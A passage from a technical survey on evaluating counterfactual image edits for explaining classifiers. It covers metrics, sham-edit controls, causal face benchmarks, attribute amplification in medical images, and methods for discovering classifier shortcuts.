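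The two scores can disagree. *DA-DGCEx* (2021) shows pairs of edits in which the less realistic edit has the better IM1 score and the more realistic one has the better IM2 score. Hvilshøj and colleagues found that tiny changes could get good IM1 scores, and that on more complex images the scores hardly distinguished three very different methods. One likely reason is that an autoencoder trained on smiling faces can copy an unsmiling face almost as well, so IM1 stays near 1 whatever the edit does. Some classes are also easier to copy than others, and researchers usually have to train their own autoencoders, so values from different papers aren't comparable.

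### Diversity of several edits

Researchers measure diversity by editing the same photograph several times and averaging the LPIPS distance between each pair of results. With five runs per image, DiME scored 0.213 and the strongest version of DiVE 0.086, although only DiVE is designed to produce different edits. The score rises with any difference between edits, relevant or not, and the DiME paper's calculation includes edits that failed to flip the label. Guo and colleagues argue that DiME's diversity is overestimated because it often redraws the background. Their own method scored 0.040 because its masks prevent this.

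The settings have a large effect here too. Jeanneret and colleagues reported 0.110 for ACE with the final inpainting stage switched off. Guo and colleagues reported 0.017, probably with it switched on, since that stage restores most of the original pixels.

### How the weights trade one goal for another

The search formula of Van Looveren and Klaise has a separate term for each goal. It looks for the change $\delta=x'-x$ that minimises

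$$c\,L_{\mathrm{pred}}+\beta\lVert\delta\rVert_1+\lVert\delta\rVert_2^2+\gamma\lVert x'-AE(x')\rVert_2^2+\theta\lVert E(x')-\mathrm{proto}\rVert_2^2.$$

$L_{\mathrm{pred}}$ is the probability of the original class minus the highest probability of any other class, and it stops falling once the other class leads by a set margin. The next two terms penalise distance from the original image. The last two encourage realism. One penalises images that the autoencoder reconstructs poorly, and the other penalises distance between the edited image's code $E(x')$ and a prototype, the average code of nearby training images from the target class.

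A simplified example with one number shows how the weights interact. Suppose the original image has the code 0, the decision boundary is at 1 and the target class's prototype is at 3. The search minimises $wz^2+\theta(z-3)^2-cz$, where $w$ penalises distance, $\theta$ pulls towards the prototype and $c$ pushes for a flip. The minimum is at

$$z=\frac{c+6\theta}{2(w+\theta)}.$$

With $w=1$, $\theta=0$ and $c=2.2$, the edit stops at 1.1, just past the boundary. Doubling $c$ moves it to 2.2, twice as far from the original. Keeping $c$ at 2.2 and raising $\theta$ to 10 moves it to 2.83, close to the prototype, so the result looks like a typical member of the class and less like the original. With $\theta$ back at 0, doubling $w$ moves the edit back to 0.55, where the label doesn't flip. If $c$ is then raised only until the label flips, the edit stops at the boundary, where the change may be too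 small to see.

All three effects occur in practice. Oueslati and colleagues increased the classifier's influence in their latent version of DVCE. Raising the flip rate from 99.8% to 100% increased the sFID from 11.65 to above 24 and produced unnatural white patches. In Chowdhury and colleagues' comparison, ExpGAN flipped every digit, but its pictures resembled the target class more than the input. When they trained their own generator with a simple penalty on distance from the original, it learned to add imperceptible noise.

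The next table gives an invented example of how the scores can conflict for edits of a single face. The classifier gives the original a 0.10 probability of "smiling". Edit A adds a faint pattern to the whole picture and reaches 0.55. Edit B raises the corners of the mouth, changing 4% of the pixels, and reaches 0.90. Edit C redraws 70% of the picture with a broad smile and reaches 0.97. The COUT values assume that the probability rises linearly as the changed pixels are pasted in. Pixel change is the average over the picture, on a scale from 0 to 1.

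| Edit | Label flips | Pixel change (lower is better) | COUT (higher is better) | IM1 (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, faint pattern | yes | 0.004 | −0.35 | 1.30 |
| B, raised mouth corners | yes | 0.008 | 0.77 | 0.95 |
| C, redrawn face | yes | 0.070 | 0.33 | 0.70 |

The three edits score equally on flip rate, but A scores best on pixel change, B on COUT and C on IM1. B is probably the most informative for a viewer, because it shows a visible change in one place. Someone who compared the edits only on flip rate and pixel change would choose A, the adversarial example.

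*Diffusion-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) recommends reporting at least four scores: the target classifier's accuracy on the intended class, an oracle's accuracy on it, LPIPS and FID. In this example, a good oracle would probably reject A. Choosing between B and C would still depend on how much a small change matters compared with a typical result.

### A published comparison on CelebA

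Zeng and colleagues' 2026 paper on FiRe includes one of the most recent comparisons. The table gives its results for smile edits on CelebA at 128 by 128 pixels. Lower is better for FID, sFID, MNAC and CD, and higher is better for the rest. The two versions of ACE use different distance functions.

| Method | Flip rate | COUT | MNAC | FS | FVA | FID | sFID | CD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
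| DiVE, longer search | – | – | 4.63 | – | 73.4% | 36.8 | – | 2.34 |
| DiME | 97.2% | 0.53 | 3.72 | 0.73 | 98.3% | 3.17 | 4.89 | 2.30 |
| ACE, L1 | 97.6% | 0.78 | 2.94 | 0.87 | 99.9% | 1.27 | 3.97 | 1.73 |
| ACE, L2 | 84.3% | 0.62 | 2.77 | 0.87 | 99.9% | 1.90 | 4.56 | 1.56 |
| FastDiME | 99.0% | 0.45 | 3.12 | 0.76 | 99.8% | 4.18 | 6.13 | 1.91 |
| RCSB | 99.8% | 0.87 | 2.24 | 0.91 | 100% | 2.98 | 4.79 | 2.78 |
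| MaskDiME | 100% | 0.87 | 2.78 | 0.91 | 100% | 0.71 | 3.29 | 2.41 |
| FiRe | 100% | 0.57 | 1.71 | 0.93 | 100% | 0.69 | 3.14 | 2.59 |

FiRe has the best or joint best score on six of the eight measures, but only FastDiME and DiME have a lower COUT. The L2 version of ACE has the best CD even though it fails to flip about one decision in six. RCSB and FiRe change the fewest attributes and have the two worst CD scores. This fits the different aims of those measures, since an edit confined to the mouth leaves correlated attributes unchanged. FVA no longer separates the leading methods.

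Small differences in such tables mean little. Zeng and colleagues state that every method used the same data split and classifier, but the older methods' values match those in Guo and colleagues' table, which came from earlier papers. Those papers made different choices:

- **Which edits count.** The DiME paper leaves failed edits out of FID, FVA and MNAC. The original DiVE paper didn't report a flip rate, so readers couldn't know that more than half of the smile edits had failed.
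- **Who measured the flip rate.** Jeanneret and colleagues reported at least 95% for every version of ACE. Weng and colleagues measured 84.3% on smiles and 77.5% on age for the L2 version. The 95.0% that later tables list for ACE on CelebA-HQ matches the original lower bound, so it may not be a measured value.
- **Tuning.** With its default settings, DiME flipped 41% of smile decisions on CelebA-HQ. After Jeanneret and colleagues increased the weight on its loss, it flipped 97%. Guo and colleagues chose MaskDiME's guidance strength separately for each dataset by looking at the results.
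- **The dataset.** CelebA has about 200,000 photographs and CelebA-HQ has 30,000 at a higher resolution. MaskDiME's sFID for smiles is 3.29 on the first and 18.1 on the second, so scores from the two can't share a ranking.
- **What a name means.** In *DiffusionCounterfactuals* (2024), sFID stands for "Single Image FID", which compares individual images with the features of real ones. Oueslati and colleagues describe theirs as a comparison of local windows within the pictures. Neither is the split-sample score in the table.

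## Checking that the edit changed only the intended concept

Suppose an edit adds eyeglasses to a face, and the classifier's probability of "young" falls. The classifier may be responding to the eyeglasses, but the generator may also have made the hair greyer or left the skin slightly smoother than in a photograph, and the classifier may be responding to either of those. Flip rate, pixel distance and FID could be much the same in all three cases.

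The greyer hair would come from correlated training data, if most of the people with eyeglasses in it are old.

The smoother skin would come from detail that the generator loses when it copies a photograph, before it makes any edit. *Benchmarking Counterfactual Image Generation* compares this loss across generators. On faces, a VAE blurs the picture, while a GAN keeps it sharp but alters the facial features and the background. On brain scans, the GAN's sharp copies distort the grey and white matter. A hierarchical VAE, which has several layers of codes, keeps much more detail but smooths the texture a little. A classifier can react to these changes even when viewers don't notice them, just as it reacts to adversarial patterns.

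### Four controls

An investigator can check an edit in four steps:

1. Run the classifier on the generator's unedited reconstruction, and measure the edit's effect from that score instead of the photograph's.
2. Make a sham edit, named after the sham operations in medical trials. It moves the latent code as far as the real edit does, but in a direction unrelated to the concept. Check that it changes the picture by a similar amount, in pixels or LPIPS, and repeat it with several directions.
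3. Use oracles to measure other attributes in the reconstruction and in the edited image.
4. Shuffle edited and unedited images together, and have people label their attributes without knowing which concept the edit was meant to change.

In *Evaluating and Mitigating Bias in Image Classifiers*, Dash, Balasubramanian and Sharma (2020) study a classifier that labels CelebA faces "attractive" or not. They use the reconstruction as their baseline because it comes from the same latent code as the edited image. For further comparison, they flip the images horizontally or brighten them.

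Extra brightness changed 19.2% of the labels, and an edit that gave people black hair and pale skin changed 18.0%. The brightness changes went about equally often in both directions, while 94% of the changes from the edit were towards "attractive". Counting changed labels misses this difference, so Dash and colleagues subtract the share of labels that change away from "attractive" from the share that change towards it. This gives −0.001 for brightness and 0.158 for black hair with pale skin.

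Brightening a picture doesn't involve the generator, so it can't reveal the generator's traces. A better control in the same experiment gave people black hair and left their skin unchanged. This edit scored 0.018, so most of the 0.158 probably comes from the skin. The pattern was similar for brown hair (0.041 alone and 0.164 with pale skin) and blond hair (−0.02 and 0.073).

This invented example shows how the controls change an estimate. After an edit adds eyeglasses to a face, the classifier assigns "young" a probability of 0.55. The table compares this probability with three possible baselines.

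| Baseline | Probability of "young" | Apparent effect of the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Original photograph | 0.90 | 0.35 |
| Unedited reconstruction | 0.80 | 0.25 |
| Sham edit of equal size | 0.76 | 0.21 |

Copying the photograph accounts for 0.10 of the original drop, and disturbing the code accounts for another 0.04. Subtracting both amounts is valid only if the sham edit disturbs the classifier as much as the real edit's side effects do, and if that disturbance adds to the effect of the eyeglasses. The second condition can easily fail, for example if the classifier judges age partly from skin texture and the generator smooths the skin. Large eyeglasses cover some of that skin, so the smoothing has less effect on the classifier in the edited face than in the sham one, and the subtraction removes too much.

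The share of the effect that remains after correction also depends on the scale. In logits, the three apparent effects are 2.00, 1.19 and 0.95, so 48% of the original effect remains after both corrections, compared with 60% in probabilities. The disturbance cannot be exactly additive on both scales.

A single sham edit is also weak evidence, because if twenty sham edits gave probabilities between 0.50 and 0.85, a result of 0.55 would be unremarkable. The remaining 0.21 includes the effect of anything that changed along with the eyeglasses, such as the hair, and only the third and fourth steps can detect such changes.

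### Face transects

Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) based their study, *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms*, on human labels. They tested which attributes cause gender classifiers to make mistakes, using grids of synthetic faces that they call transects. Each grid shows one face in eight versions, combining light or dark skin, short or medium-length hair, and a male or female appearance.

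To make the grids, they had people rate 5,000 random StyleGAN2 faces. They then fitted a linear model of each attribute to the ratings to get its direction in the latent space. These directions overlapped, so shortening the hair along its own direction also made faces look more masculine. They therefore replaced each direction with one at right angles to all the other attributes' directions.

Removing an unwanted concept from an edit direction means the code has to move farther to make the same intended change. Suppose the directions for hair length and gender both have length 1 and overlap by 0.6, so a step of 1 along the hair direction also moves the gender score by 0.6. Subtracting 0.6 times the gender direction from the hair direction removes the movement in gender, but the code then has to move 1.25 units to change the hair score by 1. The correction also applies only to the linear scores.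 If hair length and beards are linked in a way that the linear models don't capture, the edit can still change both.

Balakrishnan and colleagues therefore had people check the edits. For 1,000 grids, or 8,000 images, annotators rated each face on seven attributes and on how fake it looked, with five ratings per question. Together with the ratings of the first 5,000 faces, this came to about 520,000 annotations, which took around ten hours and cost about $6,200 at 1.2 cents each. If the generator was meant to produce a woman but annotators saw a man, the face counted as a man. After removing fake-looking and ambiguous faces, the researchers had 5,713 images.

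They then used regression to separate attributes that had changed together:

$$\ln\frac{P(e=1)}{P(e=0)}=\beta_0+\sum_j\beta_j x_j.$$

Here $e$ is 1 when the classifier makes a mistake, and $x_j$ is 1 when people labeled the face as having attribute level $j$. The coefficient $\beta_j$ estimates the effect of that attribute with the others held fixed. This works if the formula fits the data reasonably well, includes every attribute that matters, and leaves out any attribute that $x_j$ influences.

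On real photographs of African and Scandinavian members of parliament, the classifiers made the most mistakes on dark-skinned women. On the transects, skin colour had a negligible effect on the error rate, while facial hair, gender, make-up, hair length and age all affected it. Balakrishnan and colleagues attribute the difference to hair length. Almost none of the light-skinned women in the photographs have short hair, so mistakes caused by short hair look like mistakes caused by dark skin. The researchers had trained both classifiers themselves, so the result doesn't show that skin colour was irrelevant in the commercial systems that earlier research had examined.

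Some attributes remained entangled. The generator often added a beard when it lengthened a man's hair, which probably hid any tendency of the classifiers to mistake long-haired men for women. It also tended to add earrings when it made a dark-skinned face female. The regression can adjust for the beards because people had rated them, but not for the earrings, which nobody had annotated.

*Benchmarking Algorithmic Bias in Face Recognition* (2023) extends the approach to systems that decide whether two pictures show the same person. Its test set has 48,000 pairs of synthetic images and 555,000 human annotations, including judgements of whether the two pictures in a pair look like the same person.

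### Composition, reversibility and effectiveness

Some tests need only the generator and a few oracles, which helps when collecting half a million labels is impractical. Monteiro, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring axiomatic soundness of counterfactual image models*, derive three such tests from properties that hold in every causal model. Let $f(x,a,a^*)$ be the generator's edit of an image $x$ from attributes $a$ to attributes $a^*$, and let $d$ be a distance between images.

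- Composition is the distance $d\bigl(x, f(x,a,a)\bigr)$ after a null edit, which leaves every attribute at its present value. It should be zero. Repeating the null edit, for example ten times, makes small losses easier to see.
- Reversibility is the distance from the original after an edit and its reversal, $d\bigl(x, f(f(x,a,a^*),a^*,a)\bigr)$. It should also be zero, provided the change is one that can be undone.
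- Effectiveness is how closely an oracle's reading of the edited image matches $a^*$. Monteiro and colleagues change one attribute at a time and check the others as well.

They tried the tests on handwritten digits that they had coloured. In one version of the training data, the colour was unrelated to the digit, while in another, each digit had its own narrow range of colours. All the test images had random colours. The table gives results for edits that should change the digit and keep the colour, with colour error in percentage points of the full range of hues.

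| Generator | Distance after one null edit | Correct digit after the edit | Colour error after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always returns the original | 0.00 | 10.5% | 1.4 |
| VAE that ignores the original and uses a random code | 19.04 | 97.1% | 1.3 |
| VAE, colours unrelated to digits | 5.98 | 98.7% | 1.3 |
| VAE, each digit with its own colours | 9.20 | 97.1% | 10.7 |
| Same, with resampled training data | 8.63 | 96.9% | 6.4 |
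| Same, resampled, with 1% of digits coloured at random | 6.67 | 99.1% | 2.3 |

The VAE trained on correlated data drew the right digit 97.1% of the time, almost as often as the one trained on uncorrelated data. An oracle that checked only the digit would not have detected that the edit also changed the colour.

Resampling selects training images so that digit and colour are independent, but it needs at least a few examples of every combination. When every digit followed the colour rule, resampling reduced the error only from 10.7 to 6.4. When 1% of the digits had random colours, the error with resampling was 2.3. Adding a few counterexamples to a biased dataset may therefore help more than improving the generator's architecture.

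No single score is enough, as the first two rows of the table show. *Counterfactual Generative Modeling with Variational Causal Inference* (2024) concludes that the tests can rank two generators only if one clearly wins on all three. Monteiro and colleagues saw the trade-off on CelebA-HQ with a hierarchical VAE that has 42 sets of codes. Keeping all 42 from the original face gave a null-edit distance of 3.7 and an effectiveness score for smiling of 0.848 out of 1. Keeping only eight raised effectiveness to 0.933 but increased the distance to 20.9.

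Repeated null edits can also show how much of the original image a generator loses. After ten null edits, the VAE trained on uncorrelated colours had a distance of 17.4, close to the 19.0 of the version that ignores the original, so almost nothing specific to the image was left. *Counterfactual Identifiability via Dynamic Optimal Transport* (2025) suggests a stricter test, which compares the result of making several edits one after another with the result of making them all at once. If adding eyeglasses and then a smile gives a different face from adding both together, at least one of the edits changed something else.

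*Benchmarking Counterfactual Image Generation* applies composition and effectiveness to three kinds of generator. F1 is an accuracy score with a maximum of 1.

| Test | VAE | Hierarchical VAE | GAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces: LPIPS after 1 null edit | 0.295 | 0.063 | 0.290 |
| Faces: LPIPS after 10 null edits | 0.424 | 0.200 | 0.462 |
| Brain scans: pixel distance after 1 null edit | 18.9 | 3.4 | 24.3 |
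| Brain scans: pixel distance after 10 null edits | 30.3 | 7.5 | 32.8 |
| Digits: correct digit after a digit edit | 77.5% | 97.2% | 45.1% |
| Faces: eyeglasses F1 after an eyeglasses edit | 0.810 | 0.981 | 0.891 |
| Faces: eyeglasses F1 after a smile edit | 0.938 | 0.883 | 0.957 |

The hierarchical VAE has the best result in every row except the last. It was the most reliable at adding or removing eyeglasses when that was the intended edit, but it also changed them most often when the intended edit was to the smile. It failed at 256 by 256 pixels, so its lead applies only to small images.

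The effectiveness scores depend on the oracles. In a second experiment on faces, the F1 for baldness was 0.61 at best after baldness edits and below 0.06 after several others. The paper attributes this to the scarcity of bald people in the training data, which hurts both the oracle and the generator, so the score alone can't show which of them failed. Monteiro and colleagues found that an oracle trained on digits with correlated colours classified 90.7% of digits correctly, compared with 99.2% for one trained on uncorrelated data. Resampling the correlated training data raised accuracy to 96.7%. The ranking of the generators hardly changed, which is reassuring for comparisons between generators but not for the absolute scores.

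### Attribute amplification

An edit can also exaggerate an attribute that was already there. Xia, Roschewitz and colleagues named this problem attribute amplification in *Mitigating attribute amplification in counterfactual image generation* (2024) and traced it to the extra training that De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues had introduced.

That training rewards the generator when separate networks can predict every attribute's label from the edited image, even for attributes that the edit should not affect. Suppose a chest X-ray shows a mild pleural effusion (fluid around the lung), and the network gives the disease a probability of 0.65. An edit that changes only the patient's race should not change this probability. But the disease label is 1, and the loss $-\ln q$ falls from 0.43 to 0.05 if the probability $q$ rises from 0.65 to 0.95. The generator therefore learns to make the effusion more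 obvious whenever it changes the race.

The remedy is to replace the label, for attributes that the edit should not affect, with the network's prediction for the original image. The loss becomes

$$-0.65\ln q-0.35\ln(1-q),$$

which is smallest when $q$ is 0.65, so making the disease more obvious now increases the loss.

Xia and colleagues measured the effect on a large set of chest X-rays using AUC, the probability that a network scores a random positive image above a random negative one. Amplification raises the AUC above its value for real images, because the edited images show the attribute more clearly.

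| Edit and attribute measured | Real images | Original labels | Softened labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit sex, measure disease | 94.2% | 97.8% | 94.5% |
| Edit disease, measure race | 93.8% | 97.3% | 93.8% |

A score of 97.8% would have passed a check that the other attributes were preserved. The investigator therefore has to compare the oracle's scores on edited and unedited images, and treat either a rise or a fall as a warning.

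The problem also occurs without this kind of training. Xia, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *Factored Classifier-Free Guidance*, found it in diffusion models that exaggerate the difference between the noise predictions with and without the attribute list. The list contains every attribute, so the exaggeration strengthens all of them. In their examples, an edit meant to add a smile also made the person look older and added eyeglasses, and an edit to breast density on a mammogram added circular skin markers.

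Their remedy splits the attributes into groups and gives each group its own weight $\omega_m$:

$$\hat{\epsilon}=\epsilon_\theta(x_t)+\sum_m\omega_m\bigl(\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c^{(m)})-\epsilon_\theta(x_t)\bigr),$$

where $c^{(m)}$ lists only the attributes in group $m$. The group that the edit should change gets a large weight, and the rest get a small one. For edits to the patient's sex on chest X-rays, the AUC for other attributes rose by 0.6 points with separate weights and by 10.7 with a single weight. It rose by 5.7 for the earlier method with softened labels. These rises are relative to the diffusion model's edits without extra guidance, not to real images, so they can't be compared with those in the table. Part of a rise may only restore signs of an attribute that the weaker edit had lost. The method also needs someone to decide in advance which attributes belong in which group.

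Another remedy suits edits to a particular structure, such as changing the size of the left lung. In *Segmentor-guided Counterfactual Fine-Tuning for Locally Coherent and Targeted Image Synthesis*, Xia, Sinclair and colleagues guide the extra training with a network that outlines the structure, instead of one that classifies the whole image.

All these measurements rely on networks that may themselves be wrong. Stanley, Vigneshwaran and colleagues, in *Synthetic Ground Truth Counterfactuals for Comprehensive Evaluation of Causal Generative Models*, avoided this by simulating brain scans of 2,002 people, each with and without a small deformation in one region. Since the correct edited image exists, they can compare the generator's change $\tilde z$ with the correct change $z$, pixel by pixel:

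$$E=\frac{\tilde z\cdot z}{\lVert z\rVert^2},\qquad A=\sqrt{\lVert\tilde z\rVert^2-E^2\lVert z\rVert^2}.$$

$E$ is the fraction of the intended change that the generator made, ideally 1, and $A$ is the size of all other changes, ideally 0. A hierarchical VAE mostly scored close to 1 on $E$ and changed little else. The other generator, MACAW, was more erratic and altered pixels all over the brain. MACAW was the worse generator, but an oracle trained to detect the deformation found it in 98.0% of MACAW's edits and only 83.9% of the hierarchical VAE's.

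### When one concept causes another

An edit that adds eyeglasses but also turns the hair grey is entangled. Grey hair may be correct when the edit makes a person older, since Parafita and Vitrià argue that an edit should also change whatever the concept causes.

Dash and colleagues apply this idea to photographs of faces with a structural causal model, which combines a graph of causes with equations that compute each attribute from its causes and a noise term. In their graph for age, being young influences grey hair, a receding hairline and eyeglasses. To edit a face, the program finds the latent code and noise terms that fit the original. It then changes the age, updates those three attributes, and generates a new face from the same code. When they made young faces old, the share that gained the label "attractive" minus the share that lost it was −0.136. When they made old faces young,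 the difference was 0.087.

These numbers include the classifier's response to grey hair, hairlines and eyeglasses. A regression like that of Balakrishnan and colleagues would estimate a different effect of age if it included grey hair as a separate attribute, because it would assign part of the effect to hair. This is why their third condition excludes attributes that the studied one influences. An investigator can also edit age while holding hair fixed, and report both results to show how much of the effect of age depends on the attributes that change with it.

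The causal graph is an assumption, and data cannot fully test it. Dash and colleagues point out that two causal models can agree on every observation and every experiment on a population but disagree about how a particular image would have looked. They chose not to edit gender because any graph for it would build in social conventions, and they criticise an earlier graph in which gender causes smiling. *Benchmarking Counterfactual Image Generation* gives a woman with a beard as an example of an edit that ignores causal relationships, but an auditor may need such a picture.

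Dash and colleagues also tested whether people could spot their edits. In each of ten pairs, participants saw an unedited reconstruction and an edited version, and picked the one that looked edited. The 66 responses averaged 5.15 correct out of 10, with a standard deviation of 1.64. Guessing would average 5, and the margin of error on the average is about 0.4, so there is no sign that people could tell the two apart.

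Because both pictures in each pair came from the generator, this result suggests that editing added no visible flaws beyond those of the reconstruction. It doesn't show that either picture would pass for a photograph. The participants also didn't say what had changed, so an edit that altered both hair and skin could have passed as easily as one that altered only the skin.

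## Finding shortcuts and dataset biases

Many patients with an enlarged heart have a pacemaker, so a classifier can learn to diagnose the condition by recognising the device. Someone who suspects this can edit the pacemaker out of X-rays and measure how much the classifier's output changes. A shortcut that nobody suspects is harder to find, because the investigator doesn't know what to edit. In that case, a program makes many edits that change the output, and a person looks for a pattern in them.

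### Testing a suspected shortcut

Weng and colleagues designed FastDiME for tests like the one with the pacemaker. Their procedure uses two classifiers. One recognises pacemakers and guides the edit that adds or removes them. The other, the target classifier, diagnoses the heart condition. Because the target classifier is not used in the editing, the edits are unlikely to contain adversarial patterns that work against it.

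To test a procedure for detecting shortcuts, researchers trained target classifiers with three known degrees of bias. The shortcut appeared in 100%, 75% or 50% of the training images with the diagnosis. At 50%, it doesn't help to predict the diagnosis. In a balanced test set, the researchers then removed the shortcut from every image that had it and added it to every image that didn't.

The four tasks, with their shortcuts in parentheses, were to predict an enlarged heart (pacemakers), a collapsed lung (chest drains, the tubes that doctors use to treat it), malignant skin lesions (ruler marks), and the age of a face (smiling). The table gives average changes in the probability of the label that appeared with the shortcut in training.

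| Task and shortcut | Share with the shortcut in training | Absolute change | Drop after removal | Rise after addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart, pacemaker | 100% | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.26 |
| | 75% | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.03 |
| | 50% | 0.12 | −0.01 | 0.02 |
| Collapsed lung, chest drain | 100% | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.22 |
| | 75% | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| | 50% | 0.03 | −0.01 | 0.02 |
| Malignant lesion, ruler marks | 100% | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
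| | 75% | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| | 50% | 0.09 | −0.04 | 0.03 |
| Age, smile | 100% | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.27 |
| | 75% | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.04 |
| | 50% | 0.14 | 0.09 | −0.04 |

In all four tasks, predictions changed more when the training data was more biased. However, the absolute change never reached zero. It was still 0.12 for the pacemaker classifier trained on balanced data, whose predictions moved up about as much as they moved down. An absolute change of that size would therefore be poor evidence of a shortcut.

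For the balanced age classifier, removing a smile lowered the probability by 0.09, and adding one lowered it by 0.04. If the classifier were responding only to the smile, the two edits would move the probability in opposite directions, so the editing process probably caused part of the change.

A simpler test is to compare performance on biased and balanced test images. The most biased pacemaker classifier had an AUC of 0.98 on images with the same bias as its training data, and 0.58 on balanced ones. This gap shows that there is a problem but doesn't identify the cause. As Weng and colleagues point out, if pacemakers usually appear together with text markers on the X-ray, either could be the shortcut. Removing only the pacemaker separates its effect from that of the markers, and doesn't require a diagnosis for the test images.

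### An audit of a smile classifier

Denton and colleagues tested whether a CelebA smile classifier responded to features that should be irrelevant to smiling. They trained a GAN on the same dataset. For each attribute, they then fitted a linear separator to the latent codes of 800 faces with the attribute and 800 without it. The two groups had the same share of smiling faces, so that the resulting direction wouldn't include a smile.

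The classifier's prediction flipped for some faces when the edits changed their apparent age, hair colour, stubble or make-up, although the mouth looked almost the same to the researchers. The effects were larger for faces whose initial probability was near the decision boundary, between 0.3 and 0.7.

The classifier's error rates on real photographs also differ with make-up. It wrongly labelled 19.0% of the unsmiling faces with heavy make-up "smiling", compared with 12.3% of those without it. It missed 4.1% of the smiles on faces with heavy make-up and 9.8% of those on other faces. Make-up, or something that accompanies it, therefore seems to push the classifier towards "smiling". The edits don't show which, because adding make-up often changed the hair too.

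Denton and colleagues chose not to edit the attribute that CelebA calls "male". The dataset treats gender as binary and visible in a person's appearance, and its celebrities show a narrow range of gender expression. Editing this attribute would change several correlated features together, and presenting the result as a change of gender could reinforce the idea that men and women should look a certain way. Denton and colleagues recommend editing observable features instead.

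They also warn against reading causes into the pictures. If making a face younger changes its hair colour, the GAN has learned only that the two go together, not that either causes the other. They did not test with a large group of people whether viewers see the intended change and no change in the smile, as Balakrishnan and colleagues later did for gender classifiers. Even a classifier that passed every test could do harm in use, so passing an audit isn't enough to justify deploying it.

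### Discovering a shortcut that nobody suspected

To find an unknown shortcut, an investigator can run the counterfactual search on several hundred images without restricting what it can change. A program represents each change as numbers, such as the difference between the latent codes before and after the edit, and groups similar changes. A person then looks at a few before-and-after pairs from each group and names the change they share.

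Suppose 240 of 300 edits towards "smiling" raise the corners of the mouth, 40 add lipstick and 20 fit no pattern. The lipstick group suggests a shortcut but doesn't establish one, because the generator may add lipstick to any smiling face. The investigator should repeat the search with a classifier trained on balanced data, then test lipstick on its own.

**A direction in the latent space.** Li and Xu (2021), in *Discover the Unknown Biased Attribute of an Image Classifier*, automate the search for a pattern. They look for a single direction in a generator's latent space that changes the classifier's output as much as possible. From a random code, the program takes $N$ steps along the direction, decodes each code, and records the probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_N$. It then adjusts the direction to minimise

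$$\mathcal{L}_V=-\log\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{i=1}^{N-1}\lvert p_{i+1}-p_i\rvert.$$

This loss is small when the probability changes a lot from one picture to the next. The obvious way to minimise it would be to vary the attribute that the classifier is supposed to detect, so a second term penalises overlap with that attribute's direction. The user can also exclude known biases.

Li and Xu searched for biases in a gender classifier, excluding age, eyeglasses, pose and smile, and found lighting and a direction that changed baldness or hair length. For classifiers of objects and scenes, they found the shade of a cat's fur, the number of beds in a bedroom, and whether a tower was the Eiffel Tower. Ten people named the changes without knowing which method had produced the pictures. In one of the face experiments, 68% of their answers were baldness or hair length.

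The tests with planted biases are less convincing. In one dataset of toy objects, the absolute cosine similarity between the discovered direction and the true one averaged 0.23, where 1 would be a perfect match. These generators had codes of only ten numbers, and a random direction in ten dimensions would average about 0.26, so there is no sign that the method found the planted attribute better than chance. It did avoid the intended attribute well, with a similarity of 0.10. It found the planted attribute better on two face datasets, with similarities of 0.06 and 0.17, compared with about 0.04 for a random direction in 512 dimensions.

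**Disagreement between two classifiers.** Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2023), in *DiG-IN*, look for images that two classifiers label differently. Starting from a picture that Stable Diffusion draws for a class name, the program adjusts the generator's inputs to maximise

$$p_f(y\mid x)-p_g(y\mid x),$$

where $p_f$ and $p_g$ are the two classifiers' probabilities for class $y$. It adjusts the starting noise and the numerical codes for the text, so nobody has to describe the weakness in words first.

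One search compared an ordinary ImageNet classifier with CLIP, which chooses the class whose name best matches the picture. It showed that CLIP often responds to parts of a name. CLIP labelled waffles "waffle iron", stone arch bridges "steel arch bridge", and a spoon on a wooden table "wooden spoon". It also labelled an image of outer space with the words "space bar" in front of it "space bar", the class for the keyboard key.

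To confirm these findings, Augustin and colleagues searched LAION-5B, a very large collection of images from the internet, for similar pictures. CLIP made the same mistakes on them, which shows that the mistakes occur on real images but not how often. For the bridges, they also measured a rate on ImageNet's validation set, where CLIP labels 14% of the viaduct photographs (7 of 50) "steel arch bridge". When they edited the misclassified photographs until CLIP classified them as "viaduct", the shape of the arch changed, which suggests that CLIP uses the arch's shape to tell the two classes apart.

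The method can't find a shortcut that both classifiers use equally, because their probabilities then rise and fall together. It also finds differences that aren't shortcuts. One search produced images of empty wine glasses that one classifier labelled "goblet" and the other "red wine", and both labels were wrong.

DiG-IN can also test individual neurons in a classifier's last layer. Earlier researchers had labelled some of these neurons as responding to the background instead of the object. DiG-IN edits photographs to raise or lower such a neuron's activation while keeping the object the same. These edits added or removed sand for the class "fiddler crab" and dry grass for "prairie chicken", and the classifier's confidence changed greatly in both cases. Another edit altered only the surface of the water around a fireboat and changed the classifier's prediction to "great white shark".

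**Edits to a caption.** Prabhu, Yenamandra and colleagues (2023), in *LANCE*, use language to choose the edits. The method has five steps:

1. An image-captioning model describes a test photograph.
2. A language model changes one thing in the caption: the subject, another object, the background, an adjective, or the medium, such as "photo" to "painting". A filter rejects changes to the object that the classifier should recognise.
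3. Stable Diffusion edits the photograph to match the new caption.
4. The target classifier labels the result.
5. A program groups similar changes of wording and ranks the groups by their average effect on the probability of the correct class.

Prabhu and colleagues applied this to 15 ImageNet classes that classifiers often recognise from their surroundings. The table shows the share of images each classifier labelled correctly. "Random edits" replace a random word in the caption.

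| Classifier | Original photographs | Unedited reconstructions | Random edits | LANCE edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 79.9% | 79.9% | 78.8% | 74.0% |
| ViT-B | 85.4% | 85.4% | 81.9% | 79.0% |
| ConvNeXt | 85.4% | 85.2% | 85.8% | 81.2% |
| CLIP | 56.3% | 55.9% | 50.1% | 48.3% |

The second column rules out reconstruction error as the cause of the drop, but some edits may have removed the object itself. For example, changing a typewriter to a stapler also removed the space bar that the classifier was supposed to find. Fifteen people checked 50 edited images and judged the original label still plausible for 95% of them. If the remaining 5% is typical of all the edited images, mistakes like this could account for much of the drop of 4 to 8 percentage points.

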